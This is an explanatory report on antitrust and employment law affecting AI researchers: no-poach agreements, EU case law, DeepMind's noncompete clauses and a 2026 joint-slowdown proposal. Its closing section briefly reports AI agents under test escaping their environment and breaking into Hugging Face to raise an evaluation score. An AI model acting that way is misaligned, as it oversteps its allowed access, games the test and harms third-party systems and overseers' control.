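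Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in a particular market. The companies can reply that it benefited competition, and the plaintiff can then try to show that the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. This usually takes expensive economic evidence, and most plaintiffs lose, though not all. *Antitrust at Work* (Roberti, Raut and Buckman, 2025) notes that in *Law v. NCAA* a federal appeals court found a cap on college coaches' pay unlawful under the rule of reason.

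The Silicon Valley cases never resolved which test applies. The employees had asked Koh to use the per se rule, but the companies settled before she ruled on the request (Koh, 2015, preliminary approval order). Judges in several later criminal cases accepted that bare no-poach or wage-fixing agreements could be illegal per se.

### Restraints that are part of a wider collaboration

A restraint on hiring can escape the per se rule if it is ancillary, meaning secondary to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary to make that collaboration work. The leading example is *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare*, decided in 2021 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. AMN supplied hospitals with travelling nurses. When it didn't have enough, it passed assignments to other agencies, including Aya, on condition that Aya didn't solicit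 AMN's employees. After the relationship broke down, Aya sued.

The Ninth Circuit decided that AMN could reasonably want this protection before sharing work with a competitor that might otherwise take its nurses. Hospitals benefited because the two agencies could fill more posts together. The court therefore applied the rule of reason, and Aya lost because it couldn't show that the term had substantially harmed competition.

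Lenard made a similar argument for the Silicon Valley agreements, saying that companies may be less willing to work together if they expect to lose their best people. Apple and Google did collaborate, but the Department of Justice objected that the agreements went further than any collaboration needed, because none of them was limited by place, type of job, product or time.

### California's additional rules

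Most American frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from working in a lawful profession, trade or business. The section is best known for voiding noncompete clauses, but since 2024 it has explicitly covered contracts that the restrained worker didn't sign, which include most no-poach agreements. Section 16600.5, which took effect the same year, makes void restraints unenforceable wherever and whenever they were signed. It also lets employees and job applicants sue employers that enter into such contracts or try to enforce them.

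It is unclear how far this applies to contracts between companies. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court applied a rule of reason to restraints in contracts between businesses. But the state's attorney general has used California law against hiring terms in ordinary commercial contracts. In December 2025, a sanitation company agreed to pay $500,000 over no-poach terms with the food processors it served, WSGR reported. So a term that survives a federal case like Aya's could still expose a lab to legal action in California.

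### Criminal cases

In 2016 the Justice Department announced that it would treat bare no-poach and wage-fixing agreements as crimes. An individual convicted of this crime can get up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The prosecutions that Roberti and colleagues describe mostly went badly for the government.

| Case | Alleged agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jindal | Lower pay for physical therapists | Jury acquitted on the antitrust charges |
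| Surgical Care Affiliates | No soliciting of senior staff | Prosecutors dropped the case |
| DaVita | No soliciting of staff | Jury acquitted |
| Hee | No recruiting or raises for nurses | Company pleaded guilty and paid $134,000 |
| Patel | Limits on hiring aerospace engineers | Judge acquitted before the jury could decide |
| Manahe | Fixed pay and no hiring of home care workers | Jury acquitted |
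| Lopez | Fixed pay for home care nurses | Jury convicted |

The judges generally let the charges go ahead, but prosecutors had trouble proving them. In the DaVita case, they had to show that the defendants meant to divide up the market for workers, and they didn't persuade the jury. In the Patel case, the judge found that the agreement hadn't meaningfully divided the market, because it had many exceptions and engineers often moved between the companies.

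Eduardo Lopez, a former executive of a home health staffing agency in Las Vegas, was the first person a jury convicted on an antitrust charge in this series of cases. Prosecutors had messages in which he described a mutual agreement to keep to the same hourly rate. In November 2025 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $550,000, according to WSGR. Lopez was convicted of wage fixing and related fraud, so his case is weak evidence of whether a jury would convict over a no-poach agreement alone, which none had done by January 2026.

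Lab executives can take only limited reassurance from the acquittals. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but employees suing for damages only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not.

### The 2025 guidelines

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued new guidelines on employers' conduct on January 16, 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office. The guidelines warn that no-poach and wage-fixing agreements can lead to criminal charges, according to McCarter & English's *Antitrust Guidelines for Worker-Related Business Practices*. The FTC approved the guidelines 3–2, and one of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, was about to become its chair, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC Issue New Antitrust Guidelines Regarding Business Practices* reported.

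Such guidelines show companies how the agencies interpret the law, but they don't bind the courts. A year later the agencies had not formally withdrawn the guidelines, although WSGR advised companies to pay more attention to what the new officials did. The change of government seems to have made little difference to enforcement against no-poach agreements. Ferguson set up a task force in February 2025 and instructed it to look for these agreements, and the Justice Department took the Lopez case to trial.

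### Four arrangements between AI labs

If the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to recruit each other's researchers, and the promise was not part of a joint project, their agreement would closely resemble the one between Apple and Google. A court would probably apply the per se rule. Letting researchers apply on their own would be unlikely to make the agreement legal, because the Justice Department sued in 2010 over bans on cold calling alone. Good intentions would be unlikely to help either, because the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition is itself unsafe in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978).

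The damages might not frighten such rich companies. If each lab had 1,000 researchers earning $2 million a year, and the agreement cut their pay by 5.6%, the loss would be about $237 million a year, or $712 million after tripling. That is roughly four days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The true loss could be much larger, because outside offers affect a star researcher's pay far more than an average engineer's. Executives might worry more about prison, even though prosecutors have a poor record.

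A non-solicitation term in a compute partnership has a better chance in court. For example, a lab might rent chips from a cloud company that also trains its own models, and engineers from both might spend a year getting a large training run to work. Each side would learn who the other's best people are. A written promise not to approach the 40 engineers on the project until six months after it ends looks reasonably necessary, so a court would probably follow the Aya decision and apply the rule of reason. If the promise covered every researcher at both companies and had no end date, it would look much more like the 2005 agreements.

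Even the narrow version could fail. AMN and Aya competed with many other agencies for a large number of nurses, but only a few companies compete for people who can run frontier training, so two of them could have enough power in that market for a restraint to do real harm. There is also less official guidance than before, because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations between competitors in December 2024. The Department of Justice (2026) and the FTC later asked for suggestions about replacing them, with comments due by April 24, 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026).

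Exchanging pay data is not automatically illegal. If labs only told one another what they paid, a court would normally apply the rule of reason and ask whether the figures were recent, detailed and private, and whether the labs dominated the market. If they also agreed to use the figures to keep pay down, that would be wage fixing, the crime for which Lopez went to prison. The exchange can also be evidence of a wider conspiracy. Koh noted that Adobe and Intuit shared confidential pay information while competing directly for staff, and thought they probably would not have done so without an agreement not to compete.

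Hiring a consultant to collect the figures wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The 2025 guidelines warn against sharing sensitive pay data through third parties or algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The agencies once promised not to challenge certain surveys that combined old data from at least five employers, but they have withdrawn that promise. There are so few frontier labs that averages hide little. If five labs of similar size join a survey, each can subtract its own figure and work out the average of the other four. If only two join, each can work out the other's exact figure.

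A lab that decides by itself not to recruit from another faces much less legal risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement. It might do this to avoid a dispute over trade secrets or to avoid weakening a rival's safety team. Even the subscribers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 over a proposed slowdown accepted that each company could slow down individually (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

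The lab has to be careful about what it tells its rival, though. In a 2005 email reproduced in TechCentral's *What Steve Jobs feared is now the tech industry's reality*, Jobs told Chizen that Apple had a standing policy of not recruiting from Adobe, that Adobe seemed to have a different policy, and that one of the companies would have to change. Apple could lawfully have kept its policy indefinitely, but Jobs used it to ask for the same in return, and Chizen's acceptance created an agreement. Even if Chizen had refused, the FTC could have treated the email as an invitation to collude, which it can challenge under a separate law. A lab that wants to stay within the law should therefore keep its policy regardless of what the rival does, and avoid asking the rival to match it.

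## European no-poach law after the Portuguese football case

A hiring truce between American labs would also have to comply with European law if it covered researchers in Paris or Dublin. On April 30, 2026, the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, ruled for the first time on a no-poach agreement that wasn't part of a larger deal. The employers, Portuguese football clubs, argued that they had acted for the good of the whole league. AI labs would probably make a similar argument, that their truce served safety.

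### What the clubs agreed

Portugal's professional football league suspended its two divisions in March 2020 because of the pandemic, with ten rounds of matches left. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), the league announced on April 7 that the players' union had agreed to extend players' contracts until the delayed season ended, but the two sides couldn't agree on pay cuts. The same day, the presidents of the First Division clubs met by video and decided that no club would hire a player who ended his contract by citing difficulties caused by the pandemic. Clubs in the Second Division joined the next day.

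The clubs said they wanted to keep their teams stable so that they could finish the season fairly. Many contracts ran out on June 30, and a rich club might otherwise have signed a struggling rival's best players just before the last matches. The timing also suggests that the clubs wanted to make pay cuts easier to impose, because a player facing a pay cut can bargain much harder if another club is free to hire him. Ashurst's *Moving the goalposts* reports that the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, argued that the clubs had tried to use their market power over their employees during a crisis.

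After seven weeks the Portuguese competition authority ordered the clubs to suspend the agreement. In April 2022 it fined the clubs and the league about €11.3 million. They appealed to Portugal's specialist competition court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

### Why a no-poach agreement is normally a restriction by object

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A competition authority normally has to show an agreement's actual or likely effect on the market, unless the agreement is a restriction by object, meaning that it is harmful to competition by its nature. This resembles the US per se rule, but European judges must always consider the circumstances before classifying an agreement this way.

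Courts have to examine a no-poach agreement's content, its economic and legal context, and its aims. The content of the clubs' agreement counted heavily against them because Article 101 specifically mentions agreements to share "sources of supply", and the Court reasoned that the clubs had in effect divided the supply of players among themselves. The agreement also left players with fewer possible employers, which weakened their bargaining position and could indirectly hold down their pay. The Court therefore made restriction by object the normal classification for such agreements, and a judge who decides otherwise has to give specific reasons. White & Case's *Offside on hiring* concludes that the same starting point applies in every industry.

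Whether a no-poach agreement is lawful can depend on its context. Most companies gain when a competitor closes, but a football club needs opponents, and a league table means little if teams change substantially near the end of the season. The Court therefore accepted that football may limit transfers during a competition. The pandemic had pushed the remaining matches past the date when many contracts ended, so the usual limits no longer protected the competition. The Court told the Portuguese judges to consider the pandemic's effect on football, though it did not accept the pandemic as an excuse in itself.

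The clubs also benefited from having an aim that favoured competition. The Court said the Portuguese judges could find that the agreement both restricted competition for players and protected competition on the pitch. As Clifford Chance's *When Is a No-Poach Agreement a ‘By-Object’ Restriction?* explains, a legitimate aim that does nothing for competition is irrelevant to whether an agreement is a by-object restriction.

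### When a public-interest aim can save an agreement

If the Portuguese court decides that the agreement was not a restriction by object, it can still find that the agreement restricted competition in practice. The clubs could then argue that it served a legitimate aim in the public interest. Clifford Chance (2026) traces this defence to *Wouters*, a 2002 judgment about a ban on partnerships between Dutch lawyers and accountants, and to *Meca-Medina*, which extended it to sport.

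The Court accepted that keeping sporting competitions regular and fair is in the public interest. The clubs would still have to prove that their agreement was suitable for achieving that aim, that no less restrictive measure would have worked equally well, and that the harm to competition was not out of proportion to the benefit. The Court left those questions to the Portuguese judges.

Companies can't use the public-interest defence for a restriction by object. They can rely only on the exemption in Article 101(3), which is harder to get. They must show that their agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, and that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. They must also show that the restriction is indispensable and doesn't let them eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Ashurst notes that the Commission has called the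 net benefits of no-poach agreements "at best uncertain", so employers can't expect much from this exemption.

### What the Portuguese court still has to decide

Ashurst thinks the judgment makes it unlikely that the Portuguese court will find a restriction by object. But that court had already said it doubted whether the agreement was necessary and proportionate, so the clubs could still lose even if it finds no restriction by object.

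Nicholas Emiliou, the advocate general who gave the Court of Justice an independent opinion before it ruled, was more sympathetic. He thought the effect on players was relatively minor, because they could join a foreign club at any time and any Portuguese club after the season. He also thought better alternatives were hard to identify in an emergency. However, the First Division clubs finished the season while their agreement was suspended, helped by a deal with the union that automatically extended expiring contracts. They could apparently have managed without the agreement, though they couldn't have been sure of that in early April.

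The Portuguese court does not appear to have ruled yet in the football case, and Clifford Chance still treated the outcome as open in August 2026. In a separate no-poach case in March 2026, the court upheld a €3.1 million fine on three companies in the technology group Inetum, according to The Portugal Post's *Portugal's Labor Court Breaks Ground*.

The case against the clubs might once have lapsed through delay. The Portuguese law firm PLMJ (2026) described how €225 million in fines on banks lapsed because of a narrow interpretation of the time limits for cases referred to the Court of Justice. The clubs' case spent more than two years at that court. A law intended to stop pending competition cases from lapsing in this way took effect in August 2026, according to Executive Digest's *Lei para evitar prescrição de processos sobre concorrência pendentes em vigor* (2026).

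### Delivery Hero, Glovo and stakes in rivals

The Commission's first fine over a no-poach agreement involved Delivery Hero, a German food delivery company, and Glovo, a Spanish rival it partly owned. Delivery Hero bought 15% of Glovo in July 2018. It had raised its stake to 37.4% before it took control in July 2022, according to Hengeler Mueller's *From Food Delivery under Full Scrutiny*.

The shareholders' agreements contained promises not to hire each other's senior staff. In October 2018, Glovo tried to recruit a senior manager from Delivery Hero. Delivery Hero proposed that neither company approach any of the other's employees, and Glovo agreed. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025), this wider promise had no end date, covered the whole European Economic Area and excluded delivery riders.

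The companies also exchanged secret information about prices and strategy, and from January 2020 they divided up national markets. Delivery Hero had seats on Glovo's board, where it could see Glovo's plans and influence them. The Commission fined Delivery Hero €223 million and Glovo about €106 million, as Fortune (2025) reported. The law firm O'Melveny pointed out that the Commission treated all three practices as a single infringement, so the €329 million total covers more than the no-poach agreement.

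The Commission decided that the investment did not justify the hiring restrictions. The restrictions had no limit in time or territory, protected both companies in practice, and did not apply equally to all of Glovo's investors. Under EU guidance, a company that buys control of another can usually stop the sellers from recruiting essential staff for up to three years, but this guidance does not cover the purchase of a minority stake.

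Several large AI companies are in a position similar to Delivery Hero's before 2022. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and all three investors also train their own models and recruit researchers. Owning part of a competitor is legal, and nobody appears to have accused these companies of using their stakes to restrict hiring. But an investment gives executives regular reasons to talk, and it sometimes comes with a contract in which a promise not to poach staff can look routine.

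A stake in a lab can also discourage an investor from poaching its researchers, even without an agreement. If an investor owns 10% of a lab and hires away a researcher worth $100 million to that lab, the investor bears $10 million of the loss. It may therefore decide on its own to recruit elsewhere, which makes it harder for an authority to infer an agreement from hiring patterns alone. Emails between the investor and the lab would be more informative, as emails between employers were in the Silicon Valley no-poach cases.

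A European fine could cost a large lab more than the US damages estimated earlier. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, or about $20 billion for a company with Meta's 2025 revenue. An actual fine would probably be much smaller, since the calculation starts from sales in the affected European market.

### A safety agreement between AI labs

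Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise not to hire one another's AI researchers for two years, because they think bidding for researchers makes them all rush. The promise covers their EU offices. London is outside the EU, but Britain has its own competition law.

European authorities have already looked into no-poach agreements for workers similar to AI researchers. Romania fined eight automotive and engineering companies a total of €32.15 million in January 2026 over no-poach agreements for specialised staff, according to Ashurst. The Commission has also inspected companies that build data centres over suspected no-poach agreements, RTÉ reported.

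The terms of the labs' agreement would be at least as damaging as those of the clubs' agreement, which only covered players who broke their contracts. The labs' agreement would probably still be a restriction by object even if it allowed researchers to apply on their own. The Commission treated Delivery Hero and Glovo's ban on approaching staff as one, partly because Glovo relied on active recruiting when skilled people were scarce, as frontier labs do.

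AI labs defending a no-poach agreement would get less help from their economic context than the football clubs got from theirs. Benfica can't play a season without opponents, but OpenAI could still sell its models if Anthropic closed. AI development also has no equivalent of the end of a season, after which researchers could move freely. The labs could describe the race as an emergency, but they would have to explain how it disrupted normal competition between them, since even the pandemic was not in itself an excuse for the clubs.

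The labs' case would most likely fail on the argument about aims. Preventing a disaster matters far more than finishing a football season, but it doesn't make the market more competitive. A court would therefore probably regard safety as a legitimate aim, but one irrelevant to whether the agreement is a restriction by object.

The labs might argue instead that a truce protects competition by stopping the richest company from stripping smaller rivals of their researchers. Character.AI's experience after Google hired its founders illustrates the danger. But a truce that included Meta would have made it harder for Meta to catch up with the leading labs. The argument also fits badly with the labs' stated purpose if they want a truce because close competition makes them careless, since it defends the truce as a way to keep competition close.

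If a court nevertheless decided that the agreement restricted competition only by effect, the labs could use the public-interest defence. Protecting people from dangerous AI ought to qualify as a legitimate aim, but saving on salaries would not because, according to White & Case, commercial interests don't count.

It is uncertain whether three companies could use this defence. The Court applied it to coordination between an association and its members, and the Portuguese league had apparently endorsed the clubs' agreement. Ashurst says it is unclear whether clubs acting without that support would get the same treatment, and Hogan Lovells reads the defence as covering agreements made under a professional or sporting body. The labs could act through a trade association, but that might not protect them. WSGR reported that Slovakia's competition authority penalised an association whose code of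 ethics forbade members to poach one another's employees.

The labs would then have to show that stopping the bidding reduces danger, and that they couldn't get the same benefit by testing their models for longer or paying safety researchers more. Proportionality is also a difficulty. The Portuguese players could sign for foreign clubs, and an AI researcher could similarly join Meta or a Chinese lab. If those jobs are unattractive, the agreement may slow the race more, but it also does more harm to researchers, which is harder to justify.

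The exemption in Article 101(3) would not be much easier to obtain. The labs could argue that a safer model is a better product and that customers would share the benefit, but they would still have to prove that a hiring ban was indispensable to making the model safer.

### What evidence would help

Records dated before the agreement would help the labs most. They might show that a lab had cut a particular safety test short because a rival hired the people running it, and that higher retention pay had failed to keep them. A request from a public safety agency would help show that the labs were not simply trying to save money. The agreement should be short and cover only the people whose departure would cause the danger. This evidence would be most useful under the public-interest defence, so the labs would still need to explain convincingly why their agreement was not a restriction by object.

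Labs would have a better chance of justifying a no-poach promise that supports a specific joint project. For example, two labs might each lend ten researchers to a three-month investigation of a security breach and promise not to recruit the other's ten until it ends. The promise could escape Article 101 as an ancillary restraint if the investigation itself doesn't restrict competition and the promise is objectively necessary and proportionate. According to Hengeler Mueller, the companies would have to show that others in their position would have refused to take part without it. Mutual promises are harder to justify, so each lab should be able to explain why it needs the protection. The labs would also have to consider whether a confidentiality agreement would be enough.

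In 2025 France's competition authority treated general no-poach agreements differently from non-solicitation clauses in partnership contracts. It imposed fines of €29.5 million over general no-poach agreements between engineering and technology consultancies. It also examined non-solicitation clauses in partnership contracts between several of the same companies, but WSGR reports that it closed that part of the case because the clauses had no anticompetitive purpose and there was too little evidence that they had harmed competition.

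## Google DeepMind's noncompete clauses and other restraints a single lab can impose

A lab can, on its own, make it harder for its researchers to join a competitor. Where the law allows, it can put a noncompete clause in their contracts, as Google DeepMind does in London. The clause bars them from working for a rival for a time after they leave.

### What DeepMind's contracts require

Most of what the public knows about these clauses dates from April 2025, when Business Insider reported that some researchers working on Gemini had to wait six months before joining a competitor, and some senior researchers a year. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) described the year-long wait as paid garden leave and reported Google's defence that its terms were standard. Google has not said how many people the clauses cover.

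Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had become a vice president at Microsoft, wrote on X that someone from DeepMind contacted him every week in despair about notice periods and noncompetes. He told people not to sign such contracts. He was hiring for a competitor, so he had his own reasons to object. Former employees complained that few companies will hold a job open for a year in a field that moves this fast.

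Garden leave differs from a noncompete, though press accounts of DeepMind use both terms. Someone on garden leave has resigned but is still an employee, with normal pay, until the notice period ends. A noncompete begins when the job ends, and British employers don't have to pay the former employee while it lasts. The government considered requiring payment in 2020 and decided against it, according to the National Law Review. So DeepMind may be paying people while they wait to join a competitor by choice, or because part of the wait is a long notice period.

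Nobody appears to have reported any change to the clauses since. People evidently still object to them. In September 2026, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. Twenty founders signed it, according to *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026).

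### The same clause in London and California

In Britain a noncompete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) puts the typical length at about six months and says a court would probably accept more than twelve months only in exceptional circumstances. DeepMind's longest clauses are therefore close to the usual limit. Many people obey clauses that a judge might well strike down. A researcher who challenges one and loses generally has to pay the former employer's legal costs, and the new employer might give the job to someone else before the case is decided.

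California voids the same clause under the statute described earlier. A Google researcher in Mountain View can resign and start at OpenAI almost immediately, while a colleague in London who worked on the same model has to wait. California makes exceptions, such as for people who sell a business, so a lab that buys a start-up can still bind its founders. A British court doesn't have to follow Californian law and could still enforce the clause against someone living in London.

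On October 9, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation so that noncompetes would no longer stop "our most promising startups and scaling firms" from hiring. He gave neither the scope of the law nor a timetable, according to Ingham's *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (2026) and a barristers' note, Crane's *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (2026). The Budget that followed added little detail, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. An earlier government announced a three-month limit in 2023 but never introduced it.

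Whether DeepMind's researchers benefit will depend on the details of the law. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, its February 2026 response to the government, recommends a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit above it. Senior AI researchers would be above any likely threshold, so only the time limit would help them. A three-month limit would cut a one-year wait by three quarters. If the law followed Burnham's wording closely and lifted restrictions only on moves to smaller companies, a researcher could join Inherent Labs immediately but might still have to wait to join OpenAI.

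In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission approved a nearly complete ban on noncompetes in 2024. A federal court in Texas blocked it that August, before it took effect, ruling that the agency lacked the authority to issue it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and opened an inquiry into noncompetes instead. Congress hasn't passed a national rule, so the law still depends on the state. Insurance Journal (2025) noted that Florida now permits noncompetes lasting four years. At least ten states restricted them in 2026, and Washington became the fifth to pass a full ban, according to Peak (2026). Microsoft and Amazon are based in Washington, where the earlier ban didn't protect highly paid staff.

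### Restraints that work without a noncompete

If Britain bans noncompetes, companies may use longer garden leave instead, as Ward-Brennan (2026) predicted in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*. Burnham also promised to act on long notice periods, which would limit this. Employers must pay a salary during garden leave, which discourages ordinary companies from using it on everyone, but the expense would be negligible for a frontier lab that spends billions on chips.

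Delayed vesting is legal in California too. If a researcher gets $8 million in shares that vest evenly over four years and leaves after 18 months, they keep $3 million and give up $5 million. A rich competitor can replace the $5 million, as Meta did for some recruits, but a university or a safety nonprofit can't. Vesting therefore does little to stop moves between frontier labs but makes it expensive to leave frontier work.

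Retention grants have much the same effect as noncompetes. The lab promises a new payment to anyone still there on a certain date, and must promise another before that date or risk losing several people at once. Researchers generally prefer these grants to noncompetes because they can still leave if they give up the payment.

A lab can also make each departure less damaging by dividing knowledge among teams. In the earlier example, ten people each knew a whole training recipe and had a 10% chance of joining a rival in a year, so the chance of a leak was 65%. If five of them know one half and the other five know the other half, the chance that at least one person from each group leaves for a rival is about 17%, and those people would have to join the same rival to reconstruct the recipe.

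Dividing knowledge within a lab makes safety work harder, because people who test a model for deception need to know how the lab trained it. It also makes ordinary mistakes harder to spot. The Department for Business and Trade lists tighter limits on information sharing inside companies as a possible response to a ban on noncompetes. Such a ban would make it easier for researchers to leave, but those who stay could end up knowing less about their own lab's models.

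DeepMind also restricts publication. Nolan cited an April 2025 Financial Times report that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Embargoes and noncompetes both keep competitors from learning a lab's methods, whether by reading its papers or by hiring the researchers who wrote them.

DeepMind's position in the job market has worsened despite these restraints. According to the Zeki Data figures that Nolan reported, it made nearly half of all research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but less than a fifth in 2025–26. Worldwide, it hired about twelve such people for each one it lost in 2023, but only about two in 2026. New competitors and Google's focus on products probably explain most of this decline, but contracts that make it harder to leave also give researchers a reason to turn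 down a job there.

### What happened when American states changed the rules

The best evidence that noncompetes slow movement between employers comes from American states that changed their laws on them. In 1985 Michigan passed an antitrust law that repealed its ban on noncompetes, apparently without the legislators noticing. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patent records to compare inventors in Michigan with those in other states that didn't enforce noncompetes, before and after the repeal. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. Michigan inventors became 8.1% less likely to change employers, relative to those in the other states. The drop was largest for inventors with narrow technical specialities.

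Specialists probably lost the most mobility because they have few employers to choose from, and most of those are competitors. People who train frontier models are an extreme case. However, patent records miss anyone who changed employers and didn't patent again.

Hawaii, by contrast, banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that mobility rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. Neither law changed mobility by more than about a tenth, so most people who wanted to move seem to have moved under either rule, or to have stayed for other reasons.

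In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei examined every change in how strictly states enforced noncompetes between 1991 and 2014, comparing patenting in those states with patenting elsewhere. An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement led to 16–19% fewer patents over the following ten years. They also checked whether companies had merely stopped filing worthless patents, and concluded that the loss of innovation was real. Stricter enforcement led public companies to invest slightly more, but not nearly enough to offset the loss from people and ideas moving less.

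This is much better evidence than the usual comparison between Silicon Valley and the technology companies around Boston. The Competition and Markets Authority cites the legal scholar Ronald Gilson's 1999 argument that California's refusal to enforce noncompetes helped Silicon Valley outperform the Boston area. It may have, but the comparison covers only two regions, and they differed in many other ways.

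One argument for noncompetes is that a company that expects to keep its staff has more reason to train them and share its secrets with them. The Department for Business and Trade cites a study linking a move from no enforcement of noncompetes to average enforcement with 14% more training in new or better skills. It also says researchers don't agree on whether bans raise or lower innovation overall, and it quotes an FTC estimate that a national ban might leave research and development spending unchanged or cut it by up to 8.1%.

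### How far this applies to frontier AI

Applying the 16–19% figure to AI models would be a mistake. Frontier labs keep their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them, so a count of patents could miss most of what they discover. The figure also covers ten years, and frontier AI changes a great deal even in a single year.

Mobility helps innovation partly by spreading unpublished methods, and this probably holds for frontier AI labs too, judging by the Chinese labs. A noncompete delays that spread.

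Noncompetes can also stop people from leaving to start companies. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) published an argument that California's ban on noncompetes sped up innovation because employees could leave to develop ideas their employer didn't want. Noam Shazeer did almost exactly that when Google wouldn't release his chatbot and he left to co-found Character.AI. But Character.AI never reached the frontier, and a new company now needs billions of dollars of compute to get there. Noncompetes probably prevent fewer serious competitors in frontier AI than in ordinary software, since the cost of chips already prevents most of them.

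Compute also limits how much a lab gains from better ideas, a limit most inventors in the patent data didn't face. All this suggests that noncompetes slow frontier AI somewhat, but less than they slow patenting. Economists consider slower innovation a drawback, while someone who wants more time to make AI safe might welcome it.

### What a year's wait does

A rough calculation can show how much the waiting itself could slow research. The calculation assumes that 10% of the world's frontier researchers change labs each year, that every lab makes them wait, and that the clauses don't change how many leave. As in the earlier example, research output is the square root of the number of people working. The last column uses the estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year.

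| Wait | Researchers idle at any time | Loss of research output | Efficiency gain in the field during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 9.1% | 4.7% | 6 times |

Even if every lab imposed a one-year wait, output would fall by less than 5%. If only one lab with a tenth of the researchers imposed it, the loss would be about half a percent. The real loss would probably be smaller, because some people would stay in their old jobs and keep working. The table leaves out the slower spread of know-how, which could easily matter more.

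Know-how goes out of date. OpenAI's competitors needed only about four months to publish their own methods for training reasoning models. If a departing researcher's secrets stay useful for four months, a four-month noncompete protects nearly all of their value, and the other eight months of a year-long noncompete mostly keep a skilled person out of work. Knowledge of which experiments failed may stay useful longer, so this doesn't quite prove that a year is excessive, but DeepMind would have trouble justifying one that long.

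Where they apply, DeepMind's noncompete clauses now mostly delay hiring by labs that are ahead of Google, so they don't protect the leader. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead in October 2026, and together they had hired 39% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August. The clauses would protect the leader if Google took the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic could use similar clauses in their London offices, but not in California.

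The effect is much larger for someone who wants to leave over safety. Jan Leike announced his move to Anthropic two weeks after he resigned from OpenAI. A one-year noncompete would have kept him from starting until May 2025. A job at a university or a government safety institute would probably not count as working for a competitor, so the clause most restricts researchers who want to do safety work at a more careful frontier lab. This weakens the pressure staff can put on an employer by threatening to join a rival.

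*I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher, quit DeepMind after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that he said lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner then detailed his attempts to stop the deal. A noncompete doesn't prevent a researcher from resigning or criticizing the company in this way. A long garden leave makes it harder to speak out, because the person is still an employee and still owes the company loyalty.

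DeepMind's London contracts also restrict criticism of the company. In November 2026, staff objected to a lifelong non-disparagement promise that many had signed to get the job. Dozens joined an internal discussion of it, and one told The Washington Post that the promise was meant "to basically intimidate people", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Google replied that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported. Existing staff still want their contracts changed.

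British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure of wrongdoing. This protects someone who reports a crime to a regulator much better than someone who tells a newspaper they are worried about a legal but badly tested model. A researcher with that worry might face a year without a comparable job and an unclear risk of being sued, and could reasonably decide to keep quiet.

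## The 2026 call for a joint slowdown and the antitrust suit it drew

In 2026 the heads of several frontier labs called for a joint slowdown, in which labs would limit the speed of frontier AI development together. Unlike a lab's restrictions on its own staff, a joint slowdown requires competitors to agree. The call concerned model development, but a hiring truce meant to make AI safer would raise the same legal question of whether safety can justify such an agreement.

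### From the July statement to the lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

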